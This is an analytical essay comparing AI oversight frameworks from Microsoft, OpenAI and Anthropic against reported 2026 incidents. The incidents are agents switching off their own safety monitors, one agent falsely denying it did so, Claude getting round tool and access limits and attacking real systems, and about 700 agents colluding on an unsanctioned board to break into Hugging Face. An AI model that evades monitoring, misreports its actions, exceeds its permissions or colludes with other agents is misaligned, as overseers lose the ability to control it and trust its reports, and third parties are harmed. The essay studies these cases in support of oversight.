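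In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed seven rules for companies that run AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). The rules are based on treating a model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be working for someone else. Under them, an authorised person must always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Nadella also wants tamper-proof activity logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures (Free Press Journal, *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*).

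The code is meant to produce a model that cooperates, while Nadella's rules are meant to work even if the model does not. Each covers a weakness in the other, since training may fail to instil the intended behaviour and, MIRI warns, a highly advanced system may be difficult to shut down without its cooperation. An emergency brake also meets only some of the conditions for a working override. Somebody must still notice the problem in time, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than letting it finish.

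OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It establishes whose lead they should follow through a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which in turn outrank a user's. Miller and Riley proposed a similar chain of command for a helicopter with two pilots. Under the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, agents must also keep to an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals they may pursue, the side effects they may cause and when they must pause for approval.

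Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives its highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in something it judges wrong, but it may not resist correction by lying or sabotage. The distinction is useful because a refusal leaves people in control of what happens next.

| Document | Override | Following the human's lead | Limits on taking control |
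|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft code | The model accepts shutdown | It puts human control above finishing the task | It fails rather than work around the rules |
| Nadella's rules | An authorised person can stop it mid-task | They do not depend on its cooperation | Logs and audits expose what it did |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | The agent pauses where its scope requires | A chain of command settles conflicts | An agreed scope limits sub-goals and side effects |
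| Anthropic's constitution | Claude does not undermine oversight | It may refuse, and say so | It may not deceive or sabotage |

All four are statements of what developers want. Reports of what agents have done are a better test.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Both OpenAI and Anthropic published such reports in October 2026. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent that had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app switched off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor during a routine task, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off.

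The first agent seems to have treated an ordinary instruction as a much broader permission. Whoever asked it not to send messages presumably wanted fewer interruptions but still wanted to hear about a security problem. As at Nagoya, the command did not match the intention behind it, and a short question to the programmer would have clarified what was meant.

Yet both agents were pursuing goals that people had set, so they arguably followed the human's lead under the weak reading of that principle. That reading was adequate for the helicopter associate because people had approved its methods beforehand. When an agent chooses its own methods, the principle has to cover those methods as well as the goal.

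The false denial did a different kind of damage, because an operator who believes the monitor is running has no reason to step in and would not use even a perfect stop button. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) likewise reports that the agents weakened monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one then denied it.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might reduce excess zeal but would do little about an incentive to avoid being watched. One way to tell the two apart would be to give agents tasks that monitoring does not hinder, because an agent that was only overzealous would then leave the monitor alone.

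Anthropic's cases involved restrictions that other people had set. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around limits on its tools or its access to data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and judged the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

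An agent that works around a website's restrictions may be doing exactly what its user hoped for, but against the interests of the website's owner. The aviation principles barely cover this case, because an autopilot rarely has the chance to overrule someone outside the aircraft. Microsoft's rule that a model should fail rather than work around the rules would prohibit most such workarounds, if "the rules" include those of third parties.

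The break-ins show that an AI agent can keep acting on advance permission that no longer applies. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. The permission to attack applied only to the simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

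In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

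Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins and the UK incident to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault requires the model to want power or fear being shut down. An agent intent on finishing its task can cause the same trouble, because any restriction that keeps it from finishing becomes an obstacle.

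Stopping one agent may also not be enough. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Soares et al. required an agent's subsystems to obey the shutdown button, but these were separate agents working together. An override for such a group has to reach all its members at once.

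Newer models may behave better. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model keeps to its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. At that rate, if companies gave Astra twice as many tasks, the number of incidents would stay about the same. Astra was also the model running the agent that removed its monitor and denied having done so. OpenAI is extending its misbehaviour monitoring to more of its systems, but this will help only where the agents cannot turn it off.
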